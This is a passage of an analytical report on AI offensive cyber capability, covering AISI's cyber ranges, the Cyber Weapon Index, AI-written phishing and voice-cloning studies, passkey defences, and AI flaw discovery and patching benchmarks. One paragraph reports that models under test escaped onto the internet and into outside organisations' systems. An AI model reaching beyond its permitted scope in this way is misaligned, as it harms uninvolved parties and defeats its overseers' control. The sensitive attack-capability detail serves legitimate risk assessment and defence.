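A model that succeeds at long, separate tasks may still fail at a long intrusion. Mythos Preview never failed the six longest tasks, but its newer version failed The Last Ones in 4 of 10 attempts, despite having 40 times as many tokens available. The doubling times therefore describe how quickly models are acquiring the individual skills for an attack, while their ability to combine those skills could grow faster or more slowly.

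### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, "Zero Energy", simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Zero Energy follows many standard defensive practices and, unlike the earlier ranges, has no weak route planted by AISI for models to find.

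On 1 December 2026, AISI and the NCSC announced that two OpenAI models had solved it, the first time AISI used it. The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
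| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Twelve successes in a row are impressive, but a model that succeeded only 78 per cent of the time would still achieve them in about one of every 20 sets of twelve runs.

The five hours in the headline refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage contrasted this with the five months people spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. Measuring what the models add would require knowing how long human experts take to attack the same network.

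How the models got in may matter more than their speed. AISI found that both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen models do this in its ranges before. Hutchins and colleagues' argument that attackers have to reuse their tools is considerably weaker when an agent can build new ones during a $168 attack.

The result has several limits, however:

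- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions would be harder to use in this way. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states this plainly.
- A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but AISI says they in effect began as if an attacker already had a foothold.
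- The network is smaller than most corporate ones and has no cloud systems or real users. This gave the models less to search, but also fewer ways in, since there was nobody to deceive.
- The range has automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding.

The configuration error makes Zero Energy much better evidence about what happens after entry than about entry itself. The next version will test the two separately, with one starting point outside the network and one inside. Few of the accounts Anthropic studied had used AI for lateral movement, but the range results suggest the best current models are good at it.

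The test's largest gap is that it has no security team. Thesis9 notes that the test can't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause real damage on a live network. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks took more than 15 hours, long enough for a team to respond if it noticed the intruder early. But most companies don't have staff watching their networks all night.

AISI also calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that passes every time may be able to do much more. It notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

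The NCSC does not treat the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). In its own post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the agency says it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that don't meet basic security standards. It expects that such attacks would probably be detectable. It advises organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours and to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

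The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027. This fits AISI's estimate that they trail the best closed models by four to seven months. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, so if the gap stays that size, an open-weight model would match it between March and June 2027.

### The Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consultancy, tested a wider range of models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from August, introduced the Cyber Weapon Index and used it to rank 18 American and Chinese models. The index is the average of two scores:

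- The Vulnerability Research Score measures whether a model can find flaws in compiled programs without seeing the source code. In the easier test, Booz Allen planted the flaws. In the harder one, the model has to find flaws that nobody knew about.
- The Kill Chain Attainment Score measures how far a model gets through an intrusion into a company-style Windows network, both with and without login credentials.

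The second score's stages are reconnaissance, initial access, foothold, credential access, privilege escalation, lateral movement and objective, which here means control of the whole network. Several of these are ATT&CK tactics, arranged in a fixed order. Despite the score's name, they are not the seven stages of Lockheed Martin's original kill chain, which would suit the purpose less well because it would put most of what happens after entry into its last stage.

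Booz Allen scored the models from the network's logs, because a model can be wrong about whether it succeeded. It reports that 17 of the 18 models got into the network, but only one, Claude Mythos, could carry out the whole chain. Yet it also says that four models reached full control of the network. Sanabria found the charts confusing and concluded that a model counts as completing the chain only if it reaches the objective reliably.

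An addendum with newer models followed within a week. As Sanabria reads it, Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra completed the chain reliably, and three other models did so occasionally, including the open-weight GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 appears to have done better here than in AISI's test, where it stalled about a third of the way through The Last Ones. The two tests used different networks and steps, and may also have used different software to connect the model to its tools. Booz Allen argues that this software can greatly increase what a model can do. A statement that a model "can carry out an intrusion" therefore means little without the name of the test.

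The combined index is harder to use than the two scores it averages. Claude Mythos scored 74 for finding flaws and 86 for carrying out the intrusion (the kill-chain score), for an index of 80. A model that scored 100 and 60 would have the same index but would be much more likely to fail partway through an intrusion. Attackers who rely on old flaws and stolen passwords mostly need help with the intrusion, so the kill-chain score alone is a better guide to how much a model would help them.

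Booz Allen sells cyber services and uses its report to urge the United States to adopt AI agents faster for both offence and defence. That is a reason for caution about its conclusions, including its forecast that all the models will do very well on both tests within six months. Using network logs makes the underlying scores more credible, but outsiders would need access to the test network to check them.

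Sanabria likes the simplicity of the test and accepts the choice of a Windows network, since many victims have one. But the report omits the cost of the attacks, and even a five-figure sum might put criminals off. AISI's median costs were all $429 or less, which partly answers this objection. Those figures come from a different network, though, and exclude the cost of choosing a victim and getting in.

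Sanabria also assumes that no security controls or active defenders opposed the models, though the report isn't clear about this. The scores drew partly on data from an intrusion detection system, so the network was being monitored for suspicious activity. Booz Allen could make the index more useful to defenders by publishing how many alerts each model set off, and at which stage.

### Tests that include some defence

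A few tests have included defences. PACEbench, an academic benchmark from October 2025, tests models on single flaws, chains of machines, and websites behind firewalls that filter out hostile requests. None of the seven models tested got past the firewalls. This result is more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The firewalls also ran automatically, with no team to investigate what they blocked.

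AISI has since built three more ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) compares Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, with Mythos 5, a closed model from June. On "Doing Life", a range with basic protections such as real-time antivirus software, Kimi succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. That difference is too small to rank them. Neither model completed another range, Zero Energy. Kimi refused none of the tasks. Its successful attacks cost about $42 each, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

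The tests compare as follows:

| Test | Active defenders | Monitoring and automatic defences | Penalty for being noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones and Cooling Tower | None | None | None |
| Doing Life | None reported | Basic protections, including real-time antivirus | None reported, though antivirus can block a tool |
| Zero Energy | None | Automated security controls | No response from a security team |
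| Cyber Weapon Index, intrusion test | Apparently none | Logs and intrusion detection, used for scoring | None reported |
| PACEbench | None | Firewalls in some tasks | The firewall blocks the request |

None of the tests in the table includes a team that investigates alerts and removes the intruder, so the results show what a model can do when nobody responds. Mapping these results without adjustment will make attackers look stronger than they are, especially at the later stages, when an intruder has been in the network longest.

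Alias Robotics, a company that sells AI security tools, tested attacking agents against an automated defender that closed off connections and changed the network's rules during the attack. Its paper, *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, reports that the attackers' success rate fell to between 0 and 55 per cent, depending on the setup. These are a vendor's own figures, and the range is too wide to show how much active defence helps.

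Defenders also have to notice the attack. For two weeks, AISI had frontier models search a test copy of its own cloud platform for configuration errors. AISI reports that the models found several real problems and that a basic commercial alert system flagged none of their activity. The models were looking for weaknesses rather than trying to take over the platform, and a better system might have caught them. Still, the NCSC's judgement that attacks like those on Zero Energy would be detectable should reassure only organisations with suitable monitoring and someone to act on its alerts.

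In several tests in the summer of 2026, models also got out onto the internet and into the systems of outside organisations that they were never meant to attack, mostly by basic means. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one case from its own testing, which its security team discovered on 28 July after noticing unusual data transfers. Booz Allen cites another from July, in which it says a model used newly discovered flaws. These incidents show that models can get into some live networks, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate because nobody has counted the systems the models failed to enter.

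## Does AI help deceivers more than the people they target?

Zero Energy has no real users, so the models that solved it had nobody to deceive. Deception is one of the most common ways attackers get into real organisations. Phishing messages trick people into opening a link or file, or into giving away a password, and spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment. Some fraudsters now support the story with a cloned voice or a faked video, known as a deepfake.

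Potter and colleagues found that AI's real-world impact was strongest in attacks on people, and that defences lagged. Companies already use AI to detect fraud, and one uses a chatbot with a "grandma" voice to waste phone scammers' time. But most of the proposed defences against deepfakes and fake accounts that the team reviewed address older attacks rather than the ones frontier AI makes possible.

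### Why stage-based maps leave little room for deception

Suppose an accounts clerk gets an email from a fraudster posing as a supplier and pays $80,000 into the wrong account. In the kill chain, studying the company is reconnaissance, sending the email is delivery, and taking the money is actions on objectives. The fraud doesn't use the other stages because nobody breaks into a machine. It works only if the fraudster persuades the clerk, but the kill chain has no stage for persuasion.

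ATT&CK has a similar problem because it catalogues intrusions into computer systems. It lists phishing under initial access. In April 2026 it added a social engineering technique, which includes email spoofing and impersonation, according to the security company SCYTHE. This technique belongs to the stealth tactic, according to Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, so a count by tactic would group a fake call from the chief executive with disguised malware.

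MITRE (2026) now has a separate catalogue for fraud, the Fight Fraud Framework, with two tactics that ATT&CK lacks. Positioning covers what fraudsters do to prepare the theft once they have access, and monetization covers how they convert stolen assets into money. The money laundering in the earlier example would fall under monetization.

The CSF puts staff training and identity checks under Protect, and mail filtering and deepfake detection under Detect. Only mail filtering and deepfake detection fit any of the five defence steps that Potter and colleagues use, and both fall under attack detection. Rules for approving payments usually belong to the finance department, so a security team that maps only its own work could miss them.

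### Growth figures and recorded losses

Potter and colleagues cite a 135 per cent rise in advanced social engineering from January to February 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and a 260 per cent rise in voice phishing between the last quarters of 2022 and 2023. Neither figure shows that AI caused the rise. A change over one month could be chance, and voice phishing doesn't require a cloned voice.

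Newer figures from security vendors have similar problems. *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* (Expert Insights, 2026) reports that Hoxhunt, which sells phishing training, found a 14-fold rise in AI-generated phishing late in 2025. For most of that year, AI-generated phishing had made up less than 5 per cent of the attacks Hoxhunt observed, so a 14-fold rise would bring it to 14 per cent if it started at 1 per cent, or 56 per cent if it started at 4 per cent. Total phishing may not have changed, since criminals could have switched from old templates to AI. *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (Osterman Research, 2025) points out that an earlier Hoxhunt comparison of AI and human phishing used data only from people trained on the company's own platform.

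Surveys and single cases show that deepfake fraud happens, but not how often it succeeds. In Hong Kong, fraudsters used a deepfake of a chief financial officer on a video call to steal $25 million. In a US survey, one in four financial institutions reported deepfake incidents (Wilson, 2026, *1 in 4 financial institutions report deepfake incidents*), but an incident can be a failed attempt.

Official complaints give a more useful, though incomplete, figure. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints about business email compromise, with losses of $3.05 billion. Only 135 of them mentioned AI, and these accounted for $30 million, or about 1 per cent of the losses. That share is almost certainly too low, because victims usually can't tell whether AI wrote a well-written email, and the FBI applied the AI label only where the complainant mentioned it (PPC Land, *AI-linked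 fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*).

The average loss was about $224,000 in the complaints that mentioned AI and $123,000 in all complaints about business email compromise. AI may make these frauds larger, but companies that lose more may also investigate more thoroughly and so find AI's involvement more often. The evidence from banned Claude accounts is also inconclusive, since phishing became less common among them over the year.

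### Experiments with AI-written phishing

Controlled experiments are better evidence of uplift because they compare AI-written messages with a baseline. The largest experiment on personalised phishing, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), tested 7,741 staff of a German university during its regular phishing training. Language models wrote personalised emails to some of the staff using public information about each recipient, an expert wrote personalised emails to another 100, and everyone else got a generic message.

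| Type of email | Emails delivered | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised, written by an expert | 99 | 24.2% |
| Personalised, written by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |

Czybik and colleagues report a click rate of 10.0 per cent for the personalised AI emails, calculated from emails sent, whereas every row of the table uses emails delivered. By either measure, AI made little difference to generic phishing, while AI-written personalised emails got well over twice as many clicks as generic ones.

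Part of that difference arises because only people with public information online could get a personalised email, whereas most recipients of the generic ones had none. Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to a few hundred people with public information. Between 5.6 and 7.6 per cent clicked on the AI-written version, depending on how much information was available about them. Among people with public information, personalisation raised the click rate by roughly half overall, but it made almost no difference for those with the most information (6.3 against 5.6 per cent). These estimates are rough because the comparison groups had only about 100 people each.

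The study used only two generic messages, one written by a person and one by AI, so the choice of those messages matters too. Conference Intel's *Pwning User Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting* reports that in a trial with more than 19,000 hospital employees, between 2 and 30 per cent fell for a simulated phishing email, depending on the message. A better generic message could have removed much of the apparent benefit of personalisation.

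The expert's emails were more than twice as effective as the AI's, but they were far more expensive. Each took seven minutes of skilled work, or about 29 minutes per click, while the AI emails cost about 3 cents each, or roughly 30 cents per click. A criminal who needs to deceive one particular finance director would still do better with the expert. AI mainly provides throughput uplift, so it would be the better choice for a criminal who would accept any of 3,000 employees as a victim.

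Czybik and colleagues think their figures are a lower bound for the threat. They used fairly small models on their own machines, and the staff knew that a phishing exercise was coming. However, the university exempted the emails from its spam filter. This probably made little difference, since the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails in a separate test.

In a smaller experiment, fully automated phishing emails had the same click rate as emails by human experts. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, sent emails to 101 people recruited mostly through universities. Click rates were 12 per cent for ordinary phishing emails, 54 per cent for emails by human experts, 54 per cent for fully automated ones and 56 per cent for AI emails that a person had helped with. With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on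 the 54 per cent figures is about 20 percentage points either way. The experiment shows that personalised AI emails can work very well, but it is too small to establish that they work as well as an expert's.

The click rates are probably so much higher than in the German study because the participants had signed up for "targeted marketing emails" and had told the team where they worked or studied. Heiding and colleagues also used stronger commercial models, mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which improved on GPT-4. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) reported an earlier experiment with 112 people, in which GPT-4's emails had click rates of 30 to 44 per cent, compared with 69 to 79 per cent for emails that people wrote by following a set of psychological rules. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both date from 2024, so today's models may do better still.

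Adding personal detail to AI-written spear phishing emails seems to make them only modestly more convincing. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), which collected 1,436 ratings of such emails, participants rated the most personalised ones 7.6 points more convincing than the least personalised, on a scale of 0 to 100. They said they would open the link in 37 per cent of cases, but they may be less careful with a real inbox.

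### Cloned voices and faces

People are poor at recognising cloned voices, and they increasingly mistake real ones for fakes. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) had 1,768 people judge short recordings, about half of them fake. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy on both real and fake recordings. Listeners recognised 71 per cent of the fakes, almost the same as in a similar 2021 study, but only 64 per cent of the real recordings, down from 73 per cent in the earlier study.

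The overall figure for fakes does not show the difference between old and new voice generators. Listeners recognised only 61 per cent of the fakes from commercial services, which are easy for criminals to use. Müller and Choong's detection software was right 94.5 per cent of the time overall, but only 84 per cent on two newer types of generator. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells voice technology.

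Deepfaked faces and video seem to be even harder to detect. Müller and Choong cite an analysis of 56 earlier studies, in which people identified deepfakes correctly 55.5 per cent of the time across all media. They did best with audio, at 62 per cent.

Such tests differ from a real scam. The listeners knew that many recordings were fake and could replay them, whereas an employee who gets a fake call from the boss has no such warning. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) also notes that most studies use short clips without context. Context could make a fake more believable, but an unusual request for money could make the listener suspicious.

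Even accurate detection software would raise many false alarms because most calls are genuine. Suppose a company receives 10,000 calls, of which 10 use a cloned voice, and its software correctly identifies 94.5 per cent of both cloned and genuine voices. It would catch nine or ten of the fakes but also flag about 550 genuine calls. The company couldn't block every flagged call, but it could require an extra check before making any payment requested in one.

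### Defences that work however convincing the fake is

Training depends on people recognising a deception, so it works less well as deceptions improve. It was not very effective to begin with, reducing click rates by only 1.7 per cent in the hospital trial. Almost two-thirds of UK workers have had no training in spotting AI-driven threats (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Almost two thirds of UK workers have received no training on spotting*), but training them would probably not help much.

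Mail filters may have more room to improve. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97 per cent of 381 emails correctly and never mistook a legitimate email for phishing. The two studies used different emails, but the contrast with the university's filter suggests that many organisations aren't yet using the best detection available. The test was too small to show how many legitimate emails such a filter would block. Even if all 381 had been legitimate, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.8 per cent, or 80 emails a day for a company that receives 10,000. Filters can also check more than the text, and Czybik and colleagues say the repeated sender names in their campaign would have exposed it.

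Passkeys protect a login even if the user doesn't notice that a site is fake. A passkey replaces the password with a secret key on the user's device. When the user logs in, the website sends a challenge, which the device signs with the key. The signature is valid only for the genuine site's address (*State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild*, 2026), so a lookalike site can't reuse it. The user also never types a secret that a fraudster could steal, whereas a victim can be fooled into typing a one-time code into a fake site. Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026), in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, conclude that the claim of phishing resistance "largely holds true" and that successful attacks on passkeys take substantial effort.

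A call-back rule does something similar for payments. Before changing a supplier's bank details or making an unusual transfer, an employee calls the supplier or manager on a number the company already has. In the Hong Kong case, such a call would have reached the real chief financial officer, however convincing the fake was. None of the experiments above tested call-back rules, so the case for them rests on how they work. The rules fail if staff skip the call or use a number from the fraudulent message.

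These defences weaken the link between better deception and more successful attacks. Suppose 1,000 employees receive a phishing email, and 30 per cent of those who click go on to enter their password. If 4 per cent click on a generic email and 10 per cent on a personalised AI one, the expected results are:

| Accounts that accept only passkeys | Passwords stolen, generic email | Passwords stolen, AI email | Chance that the AI email steals at least one |
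|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 30 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 1.2 | 3 | 95% |
| 99% | 0.12 | 0.3 | 26% |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Moving 90 per cent of accounts to passkeys more than cancels out the AI's advantage in the number of passwords stolen. But one password may be enough for an intruder, so the company remains exposed until almost every account has moved. Passkeys also don't stop an employee from opening a malicious file, or a help desk from giving account access to a fraudster who poses as an employee with a lost phone. Limiting what each account can do, which Czybik and colleagues also recommend, reduces the damage in those cases.

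### AI capability or slow adoption?

AI has made convincing messages easier to produce, while people's ability to recognise them has barely improved. For stolen passwords and fraudulent payment requests in organisations, however, most of the remaining gap between attackers and defenders comes from slow adoption of defences that need no AI, while attackers face no comparable delay in switching to AI-written emails. Passkeys have existed since 2022, but passwords are still the most common way to log in to websites. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) lists several obstacles to adopting passkeys: users can lose access if they lose their device, older systems may not support passkeys, and copying them between devices through Apple or Google can conflict with a company's security rules.

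Passkeys don't protect private individuals from investment scams, because the victims log in to their own accounts and send the money willingly. These scams cost Americans $8.6 billion in 2025 and account for $632 million of the $893 million in losses that the FBI linked to AI. Calling back works against a scammer who clones a grandchild's voice, because the real grandchild can answer the phone. It doesn't help someone who met a supposed investment adviser online, because there is no real adviser to call.

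According to the FBI, scammers use AI to hold thousands of different such conversations at once. AI does seem to help the deceiver more here, and defenders have to warn the victim or stop the payment in time. The FBI says its Operation Level Up, which targets cryptocurrency investment scams, has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to these scams in 2025 alone.

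## Who gains when AI finds software flaws?

Finding software flaws is the clearest case of one capability serving both attackers and defenders. Once a model has found a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, while a defender needs a patch and needs everyone who runs the software to install it.

| Step in the life of a flaw | Who can use AI | How well AI works |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Attackers and defenders | Very well, at least on open-source code |
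| Confirmation | Attackers and defenders | Well at reproducing a flaw, worse at judging how serious it is |
| Exploit | Attackers, and defenders who want proof | Well on known flaws; the best models also write exploits for new ones |
| Patch | Whoever maintains the code | Often well enough to pass tests, less often well enough to remove the flaw |
| Release | The maintainer or vendor | Little direct evidence |
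| Installation | Whoever runs the software | Little direct evidence |

Attackers can stop once they have a working exploit, so they need only the steps where AI has the best record. The steps that protect users come later, and much of that work involves waiting for other people.

### Discovery, confirmation and exploits

AI's results in finding software flaws were modest in 2025. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge that August, competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs, and patched 43 of them. According to DARPA, they also found 18 genuine flaws and supplied patches for 11. That month, Google announced the first 20 flaws found by Big Sleep, its AI agent for searching code.

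*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software access to Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in the next Firefox version it tested with that model. Within a month, the partners had together found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

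Other developers' models can find flaws too. TechSpot (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped find more than 1,000 critical flaws in open-source projects. Anyone can read open-source code, so an attacker with a good model can search it as easily as its maintainers can. A company that keeps its source code secret has some advantage because attackers have to work from the compiled program, but Booz Allen's tests show that the best models can find flaws there too.

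When a model reports a possible flaw, somebody still has to check it. This is simple in principle for attackers, who only need to know whether the flaw gets them in. Maintainers have to establish whether it is real, whether an outsider can reach it, how serious it is and whether somebody has already reported it. Models are much better at telling whether a flaw is real than at judging how serious it is. External reviewers found that 91 per cent of the open-source flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical were real, but only 62 per cent deserved the rating. Maintainers were stricter still. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 per cent.

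AI has also quickly become better at writing exploits. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 93 per cent of CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical web application flaws, at the first attempt, according to figures collected by Doroshenko. Epoch AI found that the April version of Mythos Preview was much better still at developing exploits. Many people had missed the difference because both models scored near the maximum on the tests first used to compare them. An exploit for an unknown browser flaw has cost between a few hundred thousand and several million dollars, according to RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, so attackers who need one could save a lot of money.

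### BountyBench: attack and defence on the same systems

Most benchmarks test either attack or defence. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, tested both on the same 25 open-source systems. These contained 40 flaws for which companies had paid outside researchers rewards, known as bug bounties, of between $10 and $30,485. Each flaw gave rise to three tasks:

- Detect: the agent gets the system without any hint, and has to find a flaw and write an exploit for it.
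- Exploit: the agent gets a description of the flaw and has to exploit it.
- Patch: the agent gets a description of the flaw and has to remove it without breaking the system.

To score Detect, the team ran the agent's exploit against the flawed system and then against repaired versions. An exploit that worked on the flawed system and failed on a repaired one had used the flaw that the repair removed. Checking only whether the system crashed wouldn't reveal the cause.

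The team ran some models both in a commercial coding agent and in its own simpler software. Each agent had up to three attempts at each task.

| Model and the software running it | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 in OpenAI's Codex CLI | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| OpenAI o3 in the team's software | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with extended reasoning) in the team's software | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |

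In a coding agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 both scored higher on defence than on attack. In Zhang and colleagues' own software, Claude was slightly better at exploiting flaws, and o3 was about equally bad at both. The researchers suggest that coding agents have file-editing tools, which help with patches but not necessarily with exploits. Refusals may also have lowered the attack scores, since o3 in Codex CLI refused 14 per cent of the time. Whether a model appears to favour defence can therefore depend as much on the software around it as on the model.

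The best result was 90 per cent for patching against 47.5 per cent for exploiting, but the agent was told about the flaw in both tasks, so the gap doesn't show that AI helped defenders more. Without that help, the best agent found flaws in only 5 of 40 tasks, so in 2025 finding flaws was the hard part for both sides. Telling agents the general type of weakness raised the bounty value of the flaws they found from $9,700 to $18,705.

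### CyberGym and its successors

The BountyBench scores are for models from the first half of 2025, and later results come mainly from another family of tests. *CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. The agent gets the code and a written description of a flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. Defenders do this to confirm a report, and attackers do it as a first step towards exploiting an N-day. Turning an input that crashes a program into an exploit that takes control of it still requires substantial work.

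The best combinations of model and software succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 83.1 per cent in April 2026. Tech Jack Solutions warns that the figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic ran all 1,507 tasks and the original experiments used 300 of them. But a different sample is unlikely to explain a fourfold rise. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the method to the whole sequence from discovery to patch, with 920 flaws in 139 projects.

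The most recent scores come from Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which follows CyberGym's method but uses newer flaws. In half of the test, the agent has to trigger a flaw without a description of it. In the other half, it has to patch a flaw after seeing an input that triggers it. In November 2026, the best model, Wonder, scored 80.4 per cent overall at $3.66 per task, while MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75.4 per cent at $0.05 per task. Attackers with little money and volunteers who maintain free software can therefore both get most of the ability this test measures.

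The ranking below the top is harder to interpret, because Vals AI counts refusals as failures. GPT-6 Astra, which passed AISI's hardest cyber range with its safeguards off, scored only 41.1 per cent here. If the overall score is the average of the two halves, a model that patched 46 of the 56 flaws and triggered none of the 60 would get the same score. Other splits would too, but refusals to trigger flaws, the attack-like half of the test, seem the most likely explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4 per cent normally and 74.6 per cent in an entry marked "CVP", apparently Anthropic's programme for verified security professionals.

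These benchmarks may soon be too easy to separate the best models. The AI security company Armadin told Axios its agents had overtaken every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Its co-founder said the tests were still very far from measuring whether a system could do something dangerous in a real environment (Axios, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026).

### Why a patch that passes its tests may still fail

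In BountyBench, a patch succeeds if one particular exploit stops working and the system still passes its checks. One of the flaws was in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, where any user could delete another organisation's projects. Lunary never checked who owned a project before deleting it, and a correct patch adds that check.

Suppose the program had a second way to delete projects, with the same mistake. A patch that fixed only the first would stop the test's exploit and pass, though an attacker could still use the second. A patch that blocked some legitimate deletions would also pass if none of the checks covered them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that more exploits and checks would increase confidence, but adding a single system to the benchmark can already take tens of hours.

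CyberBench is stricter because it also compares the patched program with the maintainers' own fix on inputs the agent never sees. A DeepSeek model failed this test because it had changed the code around a crash in libxml2, a common library for reading data files, without removing the cause. GPT-5.5 fixed the cause in another file and passed. Narrow patches can still pass, though. In a second program, three models passed with small local changes where the maintainers had made a broader repair.

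Tests that check security more closely give lower scores. Endor Labs, a security company, had Claude Fable 5 fix flaws in real code using Claude Code. The fixes passed functional tests in 59.8 per cent of cases and security tests in only 19.0 per cent. Another study found that half of AI-written patches don't work, according to the title of an interview with its co-author (Bressers, 2026, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*). These results don't contradict BountyBench's 90 per cent, since the tasks, models and standards all differ.

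People also write patches that fail. CyberGym identified 18 past patches that had not completely fixed the flaw. None of these figures compares AI and human patches for the same flaws under the same deadline, and a maintainer needs that comparison to decide whether to accept AI's help.

### Found, confirmed, fixed and installed

Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software and publishes separate counts for each step. The May figures below come from its first Glasswing report and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from the same dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

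| Step | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,587 (only those the model rated high or critical) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patch installed by users | No count | No count |

The rows aren't strict subsets of one another. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without outside review, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for that. The other 1,862 came from the reviewed group, so up to about 4,100 confirmed flaws were still unreported. Anthropic attributes the backlog to a lack of capacity.

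Between the two dates, maintainers received 3,491 reports and patched 532 flaws, or one patch for every six or seven reports. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called it strange that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic had explained in May that most reports were still within the 90 days that finders customarily give maintainers before publishing a flaw. The 90-day window can't be the whole explanation now, because even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 per cent of those reports would still have no known patch more than five months later.

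Some of the apparent backlog may not matter. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic can miss those fixes. Unreviewed reports include false alarms, and some real flaws are too minor to be worth fixing. Anthropic's records are also inconsistent. About five months into the project, Garrity, who works for the vulnerability data company VulnCheck, found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches while its detailed ledger showed 202. His employer sells a competing source of information, but anyone can check that kind of discrepancy.

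Even so, the reports put a real load on maintainers. Several asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a similar load at curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, which Stenberg leads. Curl ended its bug bounty in February 2026 because so many AI-written reports were invented. Later in the year the reports were mostly accurate, which made them more work, since a good report takes hours or days to assess. Many described ordinary bugs rather than security flaws, some were duplicates from people running the same tools, and few included a fix. Once Stenberg's team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick. An AI model that could reliably judge whether a bug was a security problem would therefore save curl more time than one that wrote patches.

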